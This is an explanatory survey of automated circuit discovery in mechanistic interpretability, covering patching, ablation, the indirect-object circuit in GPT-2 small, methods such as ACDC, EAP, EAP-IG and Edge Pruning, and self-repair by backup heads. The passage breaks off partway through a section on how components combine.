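# Automatic discovery of causal models of neural network behaviour

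## What a causal model of a neural network is

A neural network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which a training process has adjusted until the outputs are right. A person who reads the weights learns very little about the procedure the network follows. A causal model of the network is an attempt to state that procedure. It consists of a set of variables and rules for how each depends on others, and it predicts what happens when someone changes a variable from outside. The field that looks for such models is called mechanistic interpretability.

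People want these models because a network's behaviour alone may not reveal its cause. For example, a chatbot may refuse a request because the request is harmful or only because it mentions a demographic group. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024) points out that refusing because of harm is far more likely to carry over safely to new cases. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists uses that include auditing AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning and predicting what they will do in untested situations.

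### The transformer as a graph

GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", as most readers would. Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI), and it will be the running example.

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the usual design for language models. It cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each vector starts a running total at its token's position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this total the residual stream. Every later part of the network takes its input from the residual stream and adds its result back in. At the end, the network converts the total at the last position into a score, called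 a logit, for every token it could output next. Tokens with higher logits are more probable.

Attention heads and MLP layers add to the stream. An attention head moves information from one position to another. At the final "to", for instance, a head assigns a weight to each earlier position (it "attends" to the positions with high weight), takes information from the stream at those positions and writes it into the stream at "to". The head computes each weight by matching a query vector from the destination against a key vector from the source. A separate value vector determines what the head moves. An MLP layer transforms the vector at each position separately. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP layer. The heads *h*₁ to *h*₁₂ in one layer change the stream *x* to *x* + *h*₁(*x*) + … + *h*₁₂(*x*).

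Because every part adds its output to the same stream, the input to any part is the original token vector plus the outputs of all the parts before it. A head in the second layer can therefore directly affect a head in the tenth. Elhage and colleagues describe such links as "virtual weights", the product of the earlier layer's output weights and the later layer's input weights. This product gives the extent to which the later layer picks up the earlier layer's output.

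This yields a graph whose nodes are the components (heads and MLP layers) and whose edges carry one component's output to another's input. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) use a graph of GPT-2 small with about 32,000 edges, counting a head's query, key and value inputs separately.

### Variables, rules and interventions

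The graph is already, formally, a causal model. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of the others. A variable *Y* is a parent of *X* if, for at least one setting of the other variables, changing *Y* changes *X*. An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. The other mechanisms stay the same, and the effects of the new value propagate through them.

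In a neural network, the variables are the components' outputs and the mechanisms are the arithmetic in the code. As Geiger and colleagues say, we therefore in a sense already have all the low-level causal facts. But these facts don't help anyone understand the network, so researchers want a second causal model that is small enough to read and faithful to the first.

For the IOI sentence, such a model might have three variables: *N*, the two names in the opening clause; *D*, the name that occurs again later; and *O*, the output. One rule sets *D* to whichever name in *N* recurs, and another sets *O* to the other name. In the example sentence, *D* is John and *O* is Mary. If we set *D* to Mary by hand without changing the sentence, the rule for *D* no longer applies but the rule for *O* still does, so the causal model predicts "John". A table of sentences and their completions can't predict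 this change, because the sentence is the same. If GPT-2 small has an internal state that corresponds to *D*, making the same change to that state should also flip its answer.

Finding such a state takes more than showing that the information is present. An older technique, probing, trains a small classifier to read some property off the network's activations, the internal values it computes on a given input. As Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, explain, a successful probe reveals what someone can predict from the activations and leaves open whether the network uses it. Interventions address the use directly. The standard measure is the indirect effect, which Mueller and colleagues write as

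IE = *m*(*x* | *z* = *z*₁) − *m*(*x* | do(*z* = *z*₂)).

Here *x* is the prompt, *z* is a component, and *z*₁ is the value it takes when the network runs normally. The "do" means that *z* is set by hand to *z*₂. *m* is some measure of the output. For IOI, the usual *m* is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

### Patching and ablation

The source of *z*₂ matters a great deal. In patching, it comes from another prompt. Suppose a researcher runs the network on the example sentence and on a version of it that ends "Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is John. The researcher then copies one head's output from the second run into the first and lets the rest of the computation continue. If the logit difference falls, that head carries information that distinguishes the two sentences.

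Ablation tests whether a component matters by removing its contribution. The crudest way is to set its output to zero. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) got noisy results with this method in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They suggest this is because zero is an arbitrary value, while later components may depend on the average output of earlier ones as a kind of fixed offset.

Mean ablation replaces an activation with its average over a reference set of prompts, which removes information that varies across the set and keeps what is constant. The choice of set therefore matters. Every IOI prompt contains a repeated name, so an average over IOI prompts would still carry the information that a name is repeated, which is useful for the task. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over prompts with the same grammar but three unrelated names.

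One can also ablate by patching in the value from a single other prompt, which is often called resample ablation. Conmy and colleagues prefer this method, citing the argument that both zeros and averages push the network into states it would never reach on real text. However, on two tiny transformers built to run a known algorithm, their search method did badly with values from other prompts and recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros.

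### A circuit found by hand

A circuit is a subset of the network's nodes and edges said to carry out one behaviour. Probably the best-known circuit in a language model is the one Wang and colleagues found for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

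The team started at the output and worked backwards, mainly using path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes through the graph. This separates the head's direct effect on a later part from effects that pass through other heads. Patching the direct route from each head to the logits identified a handful of heads in the last few layers. Three of them strongly raised the score of the right answer. These heads attend to "Mary" and copy what they attend to. When the team passed the vector for a name through one of these heads' weights, that name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The team named them Name Mover Heads. Two other heads lowered the score of the name they attended to, which the team speculated may hedge against confident mistakes.

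Path patching into the Name Movers' queries identified four heads in earlier layers, the S-Inhibition Heads (S for the subject, John). These heads attend from the last word to the second "John", and their output makes the Name Movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John".

The heads that detect the repetition come one step earlier in the circuit. Duplicate Token Heads, active at the second "John", attend to the first. Induction Heads detect the repetition less directly, together with Previous Token Heads, using the mechanism that lets a model complete "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". All these heads pass on mainly the position of "John", and much less the name itself. Patching in their outputs from sentences with different position information produced at least 88% of the drop in logit difference caused by patching the S-Inhibition Heads themselves. The figure was under 8% when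 the outputs came from sentences with a different repeated name in the same places.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, including a class of backups that take over when the Name Movers are disabled. Together the heads implement a short algorithm that finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the remaining one. The circuit keeps 87% of the logit difference when all the other heads are ablated. This percentage is a first example of a faithfulness score.

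If the explanation is right that the network works by spotting duplicates, a second "Mary" should confuse it. When the team inserted a short sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the one in which John hands something over, GPT-2 small favoured the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra "John" in the same place had no such effect (0.4%). Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this way of confusing the model without knowing the circuit. A larger gap is that the circuit does not explain what the MLP layers contribute. The team left those layers intact throughout, and the model cannot do the task when all the MLP layers after the first are removed.

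This work took people a lot of time. Conmy and colleagues describe the workflow that this and similar projects followed. Researchers choose a behaviour, a set of prompts and a metric, and decide how finely to divide the network. They then run a long series of patching experiments to remove unnecessary parts, and repeat the process with different prompts or a different level of detail. Afterwards, someone still has to work out what each remaining part does. Wang and colleagues skipped some of their planned checks on the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads "due to time constraints".

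A smaller project, *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025), applied the same approach to subject–verb agreement in the same small model. Its single researcher had 80 hours and used a shortcut search that might miss components whose effects depend on one another. The circuits grew considerably once the sentences included negation or irregular verbs. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) collects six published circuit analyses, each of one narrow task in one model. The circuits range from 8 heads, for completing acronyms in GPT-2 small, to 64 heads, for tracking which object is in which box in LLaMA-7B.

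### How this differs from causal discovery elsewhere

Statisticians have worked on causal discovery for decades, but their methods may not carry over directly to neural networks, where interventions are usually easy. In the settings that statisticians study, interventions are often difficult or impossible, so researchers must infer causes from observational data (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019, *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*). For example, *Causal machine learning for healthcare and precision medicine* notes that testing by experiment whether smoking causes lung cancer would require forcing randomly chosen people to smoke. Similarly, economists cannot rerun the economy to learn how a higher minimum wage affects unemployment. Researchers in these fields constantly worry about hidden confounders, which are unmeasured factors that influence both the supposed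 cause and the supposed effect and make them move together.

A neural network has no hidden factors of this kind. A researcher can record every internal value, set any of them exactly, and rerun the same input as often as needed. The code also specifies how the network's components are connected.

Finding a causal model of a network is difficult for two reasons. The first is the choice of variables. A medical study begins with variables that already mean something, such as smoking and cancer, but a network's neurons, heads and layers need not match the steps of any algorithm. Sharkey and colleagues argue that these are not natural units, since single neurons and single heads often respond to several unrelated things. The second is the number of possible circuits. If each of 32,000 edges can be in the circuit or out of it, there are 2³²⁰⁰⁰ possible circuits, a number more than 9,600 digits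 long. Choosing one of them would still leave the meaning of its parts to be worked out.

### Two ways to search

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) divides an explanation of a network into a "what", the algorithm, and a "where", the place in the network that carries it out. Researchers can't try every algorithm in every place, so they fix one before looking for the other.

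In the "where-then-what" strategy, researchers first find a circuit, a subset of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself, and then interpret its parts. The search needs a set of prompts and a metric but no further theory of the task, which makes it fairly easy to automate. It produces a list of attention heads and edges, which researchers must still interpret to learn what algorithm the circuit implements.

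"What-then-where" begins with a candidate algorithm, such as the three-variable model above, and looks for activations that could encode its variables. To test a match, researchers swap a variable's value between two inputs, in both the algorithm and the network, and check whether the algorithm and the network give the same answer. A successful match immediately provides a readable explanation. But somebody has to think of the algorithm first, and Méloux and colleagues know of no systematic way to choose which candidates to test.

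In practice the two overlap. Wang and colleagues traced their circuit component by component, which is where-then-what, but they chose IOI partly because it has an obvious algorithm, and that algorithm guided their search. Davies and Khakzar claim that every circuit found in a real language model up to 2024 required a full description of the algorithm in advance. If they are right, hand analysis has mostly found what people already expected.

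That is a serious limit, because networks do not always solve problems the way people would. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small transformer trained to add numbers modulo a fixed number, as on a clock face. A person would add and carry, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect and would be unlikely to have listed as a candidate. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) argues that there may be no list of candidates for a network that predicts how proteins fold, because people do not understand the system well enough to write one.

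## Searching for the components that matter

The patching experiments used to trace a circuit by hand are repetitive enough to automate. Most algorithms for this start from the network's graph, a set of prompts that bring out the behaviour, a "corrupted" counterpart to each prompt that calls for a different answer, and a score for how far the output has moved. They return a list of edges or components, and they differ in how they work out each one's contribution.

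### Deleting edges one at a time

Conmy and colleagues designed their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), to copy what researchers were already doing by hand. It begins by treating the whole graph as the circuit and then cuts edges, working backwards from the output:

1. Run the network on the corrupted prompts and store every component's output.
2. Take the node closest to the output that still needs checking, and pick one of the edges leading into it.
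3. Cut that edge by replacing the value it carries with the stored value from the corrupted prompt.
4. Run the remaining circuit on the normal prompts and compare its next-token probabilities with those of the full network.
5. If the gap has grown by less than a threshold *τ*, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise put it back.
6. Repeat for the other edges into that node, then move on to the next node, until the search reaches the input.

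The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For the full network's probabilities *P* and the circuit's probabilities *Q*, it is the sum over all tokens of *P* log(*P*/*Q*), which is zero when the two agree exactly. If *G* is the full network and *H* is the circuit so far, ACDC removes an edge when

KL(*G* ‖ *H* without the edge) − KL(*G* ‖ *H*) < *τ*.

ACDC tests each edge in a network that has already lost many others, so the order of testing can change the result. On one task, Conmy and colleagues got better circuits by going through the heads of each layer in increasing order.

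ACDC's best-known result is for a task called Greater-Than. Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", GPT-2 small prefers two-digit endings above 17. In the corrupted prompts, the starting year ends in 01, which removes the reason to avoid low numbers. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 belonged to a circuit that other researchers had already traced by hand, and they covered all five of its component types.

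This is impressive, but ACDC left out about three quarters of the 262 edges in the version of the hand-traced circuit used for the comparison. Some of those edges may have been unnecessary, since Conmy and colleagues warn that hand-traced circuits probably contain superfluous edges and lack some important ones. The choice of score also mattered. The 68-edge run scored circuits by the difference in probability between valid and invalid years. Over the full range of thresholds, that score agreed poorly with the hand-traced circuit. Its area under the curve was 0.461, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.853 for KL divergence.

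On IOI, one run found nine attention heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. It treated each head as a single node and took eight minutes on one graphics processor, though some larger runs took hours. The search missed the heads that lower the score of the right name. With the logit difference as its metric, it did not find them at any threshold, which makes sense because removing such a head improves the logit difference. With KL divergence, it found them only at a very low threshold, where the circuit had 443 edges and included several heads that were not in the manual analysis.

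ACDC can also miss a component when either of two is enough to produce a behaviour. Suppose an MLP layer responds if head A or head B is active, and both are. If ACDC tests A first, cutting it changes nothing, so the algorithm deletes it. Cutting B then destroys the behaviour, so B stays. The resulting circuit contains only one of the two heads, and the order of testing determines which. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this in a tiny transformer built for the purpose. Backup components in real networks cause a similar problem, and *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) presents a search method intended to account for such interactions.

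### Estimating every edge at once

ACDC needs a separate run of the network for each edge it tests, and the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) replaced the separate tests with edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effects of all edges at once. Neel Nanda had described the approximation earlier that year, and EAP extends it to edges.

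Let *m* be the score, such as the logit difference, and let *e* be the value that one edge carries. If *m* followed a straight line between the normal and corrupted values of *e*, the effect of patching would be the size of the change times the slope:

*m*(*e*corrupted) − *m*(*e*normal) ≈ (*e*corrupted − *e*normal) · ∂*m*/∂*e*.

The slope, or gradient, is the rate at which *m* changes as each number in *e* changes. Training a network relies on gradients, so standard software can already compute all of them in one backward pass, which works from the output back to the input.

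A further simplification comes from the residual stream. Since earlier outputs simply add up there, a small change has the same effect whichever edge into a component *v* it arrives by. One gradient therefore serves every edge into *v*. If *z*ᵤ is the normal output of an earlier component *u*, and *z*ᵤ′ is its output on the corrupted prompt, the estimate for the edge from *u* to *v* is

(*z*ᵤ′ − *z*ᵤ) · ∇ᵥ*m*.

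For each pair of prompts, this method takes one run on the normal prompt, one run on the corrupted prompt, one backward pass and some multiplication.

As a made-up example with vectors of length two, suppose the gradient at *v* is (0.8, −0.2). Head A outputs (2, 1) on the normal prompt and (0.5, 1.5) on the corrupted one, a change of (−1.5, 0.5). Its estimated effect is −1.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = −1.3, so patching this edge should lower the logit difference by about 1.3. Head B's output changes by (0.1, 0.4), but this change has no estimated effect on the answer through *v*, because 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.4 × (−0.2) = 0. In its simplest form, the method ranks edges by the absolute value of these estimates and keeps the top *k*.

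The estimates were rather inaccurate. When Syed and colleagues compared them with real patching in a four-layer model that completes Python documentation, the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects (*R*² = 0.27) and were typically about twice as large as those effects. Even so, EAP agreed with hand-traced circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. On the documentation task, running EAP first and then ACDC on the edges it kept did better than EAP alone.

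Agreement with a hand-traced circuit is a weak test, though, because a circuit can contain nearly all the right components and still fail if a crucial connection is missing. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) took the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the hand-traced IOI circuit. When they replaced everything outside the EAP circuit with corrupted values, the circuit reproduced none of the behaviour.

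### When the slope is flat

EAP measures the slope at a single point, so its estimate can be far from the true effect of patching an edge. Suppose an edge carries one number *a*, and the logit difference is 2*a* until *a* reaches 1, then stays at 2. Suppose also that *a* is 3 on the normal prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt. Patching the edge lowers the logit difference from 2 to 0. But the slope at *a* = 3 is zero, so EAP estimates the effect as (0 − 3) × 0 = 0 and ranks an essential edge among the least important.

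The remedy is to average the slope at several points between the two values. This technique, called integrated gradients, was first used to find which parts of an input matter to a network. It works because the total change in a function equals the distance times the average slope. In the example, the slope is 2 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest, so the average is 2/3 and the estimate is (0 − 3) × 2/3 = −2, which is the exact change. With only five evenly spaced points (0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3), one slope is 2 and four are 0, so the average is 0.4 and the estimate is −1.2, which is still too small in magnitude but no longer makes the edge look irrelevant.

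Hanna and colleagues call the combined method EAP-IG. Moving each edge separately along its own path would take far too many runs, so they blend the two prompts instead. Words can't be mixed, but the vectors that represent them can. With *x* and *x*′ as the normal and corrupted prompts in vector form, and *n* steps, the estimate is

(*z*ᵤ′ − *z*ᵤ) · (1/*n*) Σₖ ∇ᵥ*m*(*x*′ + (*k*/*n*)(*x* − *x*′)), for *k* = 1 to *n*.

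With five steps, EAP-IG takes about five times as much compute as EAP. It can also use KL divergence as the score, which doesn't work in plain EAP because the gradient is always zero. Plain EAP takes the gradient at the unpatched network, where the network is compared with itself and the divergence is at its minimum.

Blending whole prompts changes every activation in the network at once, so the average slope is no longer exactly right for a single edge. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG's errors were not consistently smaller than EAP's. Its ranking agreed better with real patching only near the top, among roughly the first 50 edges, but these are the edges that matter most for finding a small circuit.

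They also changed how edges are selected. Taking the *k* highest-scoring edges can leave a head in the circuit with no inputs, or with an output that connects to nothing else in the circuit. Their method instead starts at the model's output and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into a component already in the circuit.

On six tasks in GPT-2 small, the EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as the EAP circuits. The gap was widest on subject–verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet" → "are"), where EAP found no faithful circuit with fewer than 1,000 edges, partly because it missed the connection from the input to the first MLP layer. But on IOI, with the logit difference as the score, both methods levelled off at about 60% of the network's performance, while circuits chosen by real patching quickly passed 80%, so both estimates missed useful information. A cruder method,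 which averages the slopes on the normal and corrupted prompts, matched EAP-IG on every task except subject–verb agreement, so most of the benefit apparently comes from measuring slopes somewhere other than the normal prompt.

### Learning which edges to keep

ACDC decides on edges one at a time, and EAP scores each edge as if the rest of the network were intact. Another approach uses training to decide on all the edges together. Each component or edge gets a number between 0 and 1, called a mask, which sets how much of its normal value passes through. Training adjusts the masks and keeps the network's weights fixed.

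Steven Cao, Victor Sanh and Alexander Rush developed an early version, subnetwork probing, in 2021 to find parts of a network that hold linguistic information. Conmy and colleagues adapted it to find circuits. They scored the masked network on how closely its output matched the full network's, and they faded masked components towards their corrupted values, whereas the original method faded them to zero. Subnetwork probing masks whole components, so it can't keep one of a head's connections and drop another.

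Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, put the masks on edges. If *yⱼ* is the current output of component *j*, *ỹⱼ* is its output on the corrupted prompt, and *z*ⱼᵢ is the mask on the edge from *j* to *i*, then component *i* receives

Σⱼ [*z*ⱼᵢ *yⱼ* + (1 − *z*ⱼᵢ) *ỹⱼ*].

A mask of 1 leaves the edge alone and a mask of 0 patches it completely. Training then minimises

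KL(full network ‖ circuit) + *λ*₁(*t* − *s*) + *λ*₂(*t* − *s*)²,

where *s* is the share of edges removed and *t* is a target that rises gradually during training. The first term penalises circuits that behave differently from the network, and the others penalise circuits that are still too large. The multipliers *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ also change during training, in the direction that increases the penalty, so the masks can't settle far from the target size.

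The search must end with every edge either kept or removed. The mask values include a random element and are stretched slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1, then clipped, which pushes most of them to 0 or 1. A cut-off such as 0.5 determines whether the remaining edges are kept. Edge masks alone tended to leave too many edges, so Bhaskar and colleagues gave each component its own mask, which can switch off all of that component's outgoing edges at once.

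The comparison used a version of IOI with 30 sentence templates, and each method removed about 96.6% of the edges. Using 200 prompts for the search, Edge Pruning reached a KL divergence of 0.25 in 46 minutes. ACDC took more than five hours and reached 0.92, which is worse than guessing at random between the two names (0.69). EAP took 21 seconds and reached 3.47. With 100,000 prompts, ACDC was too slow to run, and Edge Pruning was faster than EAP (51 minutes against about 3.4 hours) because its number of training steps stayed the same while EAP had to process every prompt. The comparison favours Edge Pruning because it is trained directly on the KL divergence used to score the methods.

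The main practical drawback is high memory use. Normally a network only needs to store the running total in the residual stream. With a mask on each edge, every component receives a different mixture of earlier outputs, so the software has to store each of those outputs separately. Bhaskar and colleagues still ran the method on a 13-billion-parameter model, using 32 high-end processors.

A more basic worry is that training can find a circuit where there isn't one. Conmy and colleagues scrambled the weights of a small trained network so that it could no longer do its task, then searched it for a circuit that matched the original network's output. Subnetwork probing had some success in finding one, especially when it replaced activations with zeros, while ACDC was less prone to this. Bhaskar and colleagues tested their circuits on new prompts, which guards against overfitting to the prompts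 used in the search, but training a mask could still produce a working mechanism that the intact network does not use. They acknowledge that even a perfectly faithful circuit can misrepresent the network's computation.

### Taking word positions into account

The searches so far usually treat an edge as the same edge at every word in the prompt. This makes little sense for the IOI circuit, where the duplicate-detecting heads act at the second "John" and the Name Movers act at the final "to".

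In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) describe two errors caused by adding up an edge's scores over all positions. First, opposite effects cancel, so an edge with an effect of +5 at one word and −5 at another has a total of zero and looks useless. Second, an edge with an effect of 1 at each of ten words outranks an edge with an effect of 8 at the single word where the answer is decided. These errors are common in practice. Among the top 1% of edges for IOI in GPT-2 small, about 17% changed when Haklay and colleagues used a ranking that avoided the cancellation, compared with only about 4% when they repeated the same ranking on different samples of prompts.

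Position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP) scores each edge separately at each position. It also scores connections between positions, which ordinary EAP doesn't cover. An attention head at the word "to", for example, uses the keys and values of all the earlier words. PEAP takes one of these keys or values at a time from the corrupted prompt, recalculates the head's output, and multiplies the change by the gradient at that output. It therefore calculates the attention step exactly and estimates only the effect on the rest of the network.

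Prompts of different lengths complicate this, because the fifth word of one sentence may play the same role as the seventh in another. Haklay and colleagues handle this with a schema, a list of labelled spans that appear in the same order in every prompt. The subject span is "war" in "The war lasted from 1453 to 14" and "Black Plague" in another prompt. The method adds up scores within each span and averages them across prompts.

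A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, can write the schema and apply it. It did better when the researchers also told it which words most affected the studied network's output. With that information, it separated the first two digits of the starting year from the last two, instead of putting all four in one span. The human-designed schema makes the same split, which is the one that matters for Greater-Than. Circuits found with the model's schemas were about as faithful as those found with human-designed ones, in both GPT-2 small and the much larger Llama-3-8B.

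On Greater-Than, the position-aware circuits matched the faithfulness of ordinary ones with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Part of this reduction comes from how edges are counted, since an ordinary circuit has to include each edge at every position. But the position-aware circuits are also more informative, because they show where in the sentence each component acts. The method still can't be applied to many natural collections of text, because it requires spans to keep the same order.

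### Learning how to search

All these methods start from scratch for each new behaviour. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) tried to train one system that learns to prune and can be reused. MechRL uses reinforcement learning, in which a program (the "policy") tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward.

For each behaviour, EAP-IG first narrows the graph of GPT-2 small to 3,000 candidate edges. At each step the policy can remove 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, remove all of one component's outgoing edges, or stop. One run of GPT-2 small then measures faithfulness *f*, which is 1 if the circuit's output matches the full network's and 0 if it is no better than having no edges at all. The reward is the change in

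*w*(1 − *k*/3000) − *λ* max(0, *T* − *f*),

where *k* is the number of edges left and *T* is the target faithfulness. Removing edges raises the first term. Falling below the target brings a penalty, and *λ* is large enough that this is rarely worthwhile.

Khadka trained a single policy on twelve behaviours, though these were four variants each of IOI, Greater-Than and Python documentation. The policy then handled seven new behaviours without further training, including subject–verb agreement, acronyms and simple logic puzzles. Faithfulness ranged from 0.83 to nearly 1. For the six behaviours with known components, the circuits contained most or all of those components.

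EAP-IG had already discarded 90% of the graph, so Khadka tested whether the policy contributed anything beyond the EAP-IG scores. On nine of ten behaviours, the policy's circuit was at least as faithful as the same number of top-scoring EAP-IG edges. Selecting by score alone would have excluded between 30% and 50% of the edges the policy kept, and deleting those edges reduced faithfulness on nine of the ten behaviours. Briefly training the policy further on a new behaviour also gave smaller circuits than training a fresh policy for more than twice as long, which suggests that the policy had learned something general about pruning.

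The method is hard to recommend for now. ACDC found smaller circuits on nine of the ten behaviours. The policy needs about 2,500 runs of the network per behaviour, compared with an average of roughly 8,300 for ACDC, but training it took about 600,000. At those rates it would save computation only after about a hundred new behaviours, and the extra training that gives its best circuits takes another 40,000 runs each time. The policy also can't recover an edge that the initial filter removed. Khadka had to leave out induction, the "Vernon Dursley" pattern, because a faithful circuit needed a candidate set of about 16,000 edges.

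### Costs, errors and remaining choices

The methods compare roughly as follows.

| Method | Network runs for one behaviour | Main source of error | What the user chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | At most one per edge; about 3,400 to 19,900 in Khadka's tests | Tests edges in sequence, so order matters | Prompt pairs, score, threshold |
| EAP | Two forward and one backward per prompt pair | Assumes a straight line from a single slope | Prompt pairs, score (not KL), number of edges |
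| EAP-IG | About five times EAP | Average slope is only approximate for each edge | Prompt pairs, score, number of edges, steps |
| PEAP | Similar to EAP, plus recalculated attention | Same straight-line assumption | As for EAP, plus a schema |
| Edge Pruning | A full training run | May build a mechanism the network doesn't use | Prompt pairs, target size, training settings |
| MechRL | About 2,500, after 600,000 for training | Limited to 3,000 edges chosen by EAP-IG | Prompt pairs, target faithfulness |

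EAP-IG seems the sensible default for a first look at a large model. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) recommends it as the default in its software library. The slower methods make more sense as a second stage, applied to the edges that a quick estimate picks out.

With each of these methods, researchers have to choose how large the circuit should be. They control the size through ACDC's threshold, EAP's number of edges or Edge Pruning's target, and usually try several values to see how faithfulness trades off against size.

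The choice of corrupted prompts is less visible and probably matters more. For IOI, Hanna and colleagues change only the second "John" to a third name, such as "Sally". "Mary" and the first "John" stay the same, so an edge that carries only those names has the same value in both prompts and scores exactly zero. Haklay and colleagues replace all the names, so the same edge can score highly. Both circuits could be correct, but the first describes how the network uses the repetition, while the second describes how it does the whole task.

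Good pairs are also hard to construct outside standard tasks. Seth and colleagues regard this as the main practical obstacle to using circuit discovery on ordinary data. Eleven of the thirteen algorithms in their library need pairs. The other two are IBCircuit and CD-T. IBCircuit trains masks to preserve performance while limiting the information that passes through. CD-T divides each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and follows both forward through the network.

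## Components that stand in for one another

Most circuit searches score a component by how much the output changes when researchers patch that component alone. This score can be badly wrong if another component can do the same job.

In a standard example from philosophy, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Her throw obviously broke the bottle, but if she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it anyway. Philosophers call this preemption. It is a problem for the view, which David Lewis turned into a formal theory in 1973, that a cause is an event without which the effect would not have happened.

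Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability researchers assume this view when they ablate one component and watch the output. A related problem is overdetermination, where the two rocks hit together and either would have been enough. In cases of preemption, researchers can remove the components they already know about and see what takes over. This may not work for overdetermination, because removing either component alone changes nothing, so researchers may not have a known component to start from. Mueller knew of no confirmed case of overdetermination in a large language model, but researchers had already found preemption.

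### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

In the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues knocked out all three Name Mover Heads to check for similar heads they had missed, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated their path patching with those heads still knocked out and found other heads compensating for the loss. They labelled the eight strongest Backup Name Mover Heads. Four of these behave much like Name Movers even in the intact network, while the others behave differently, for example by copying both names equally.

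In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much backup heads compensate when primary heads are removed. Removing the three primary heads lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the primaries and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. The backups therefore contribute something even when the primaries are intact, but their separate scores greatly understate what they can do.

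The same thing happens in larger models. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a language model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual statements, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. When they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its contribution to the answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads to replace severed ones. Late MLP layers normally lower the leading token's score, but they lowered it less when the attention layer promoting that token was ablated. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

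It is still unclear why networks repair themselves. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, but McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair on ordinary text by ablating single heads in several families of models. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the right token, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, they count the missing 0.3 as self-repair. They found self-repair in many later layers, but the amount varied widely from one token to the next and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution. Perhaps 30% of it came from LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the network computes the logits. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream,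 so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and amplifies what is left, which offsets part of the loss without any backup component for a search to find.

Backups usually compensate for only part of a head's lost effect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that if a backup restores 70% of a head's effect, the remaining 30% is often still large enough to see. A search is therefore more likely to underestimate a primary head's effect than to miss the head entirely, though it can easily miss the backups.

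### AND, OR and additive combinations

Patching works in two directions. ACDC and EAP normally use noising, which puts a corrupted value into a run on the normal prompt. Denoising puts the normal value into a run on the corrupted prompt and tests whether this restores the behaviour.

Suppose components A and B are active on the normal prompt and inactive on the corrupted one. The output is 1 when the behaviour is fully present and 0 when it is absent. The result of patching A alone depends on how A and B combine.

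| How A and B combine | Drop from noising A | Gain from denoising A | Which direction finds the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND (needs both) | 1 | 0 | Noising |
| OR (either is enough) | 0 | 1 | Denoising |
| Additive (each supplies half) | 0.5 | 0.5 | Both |

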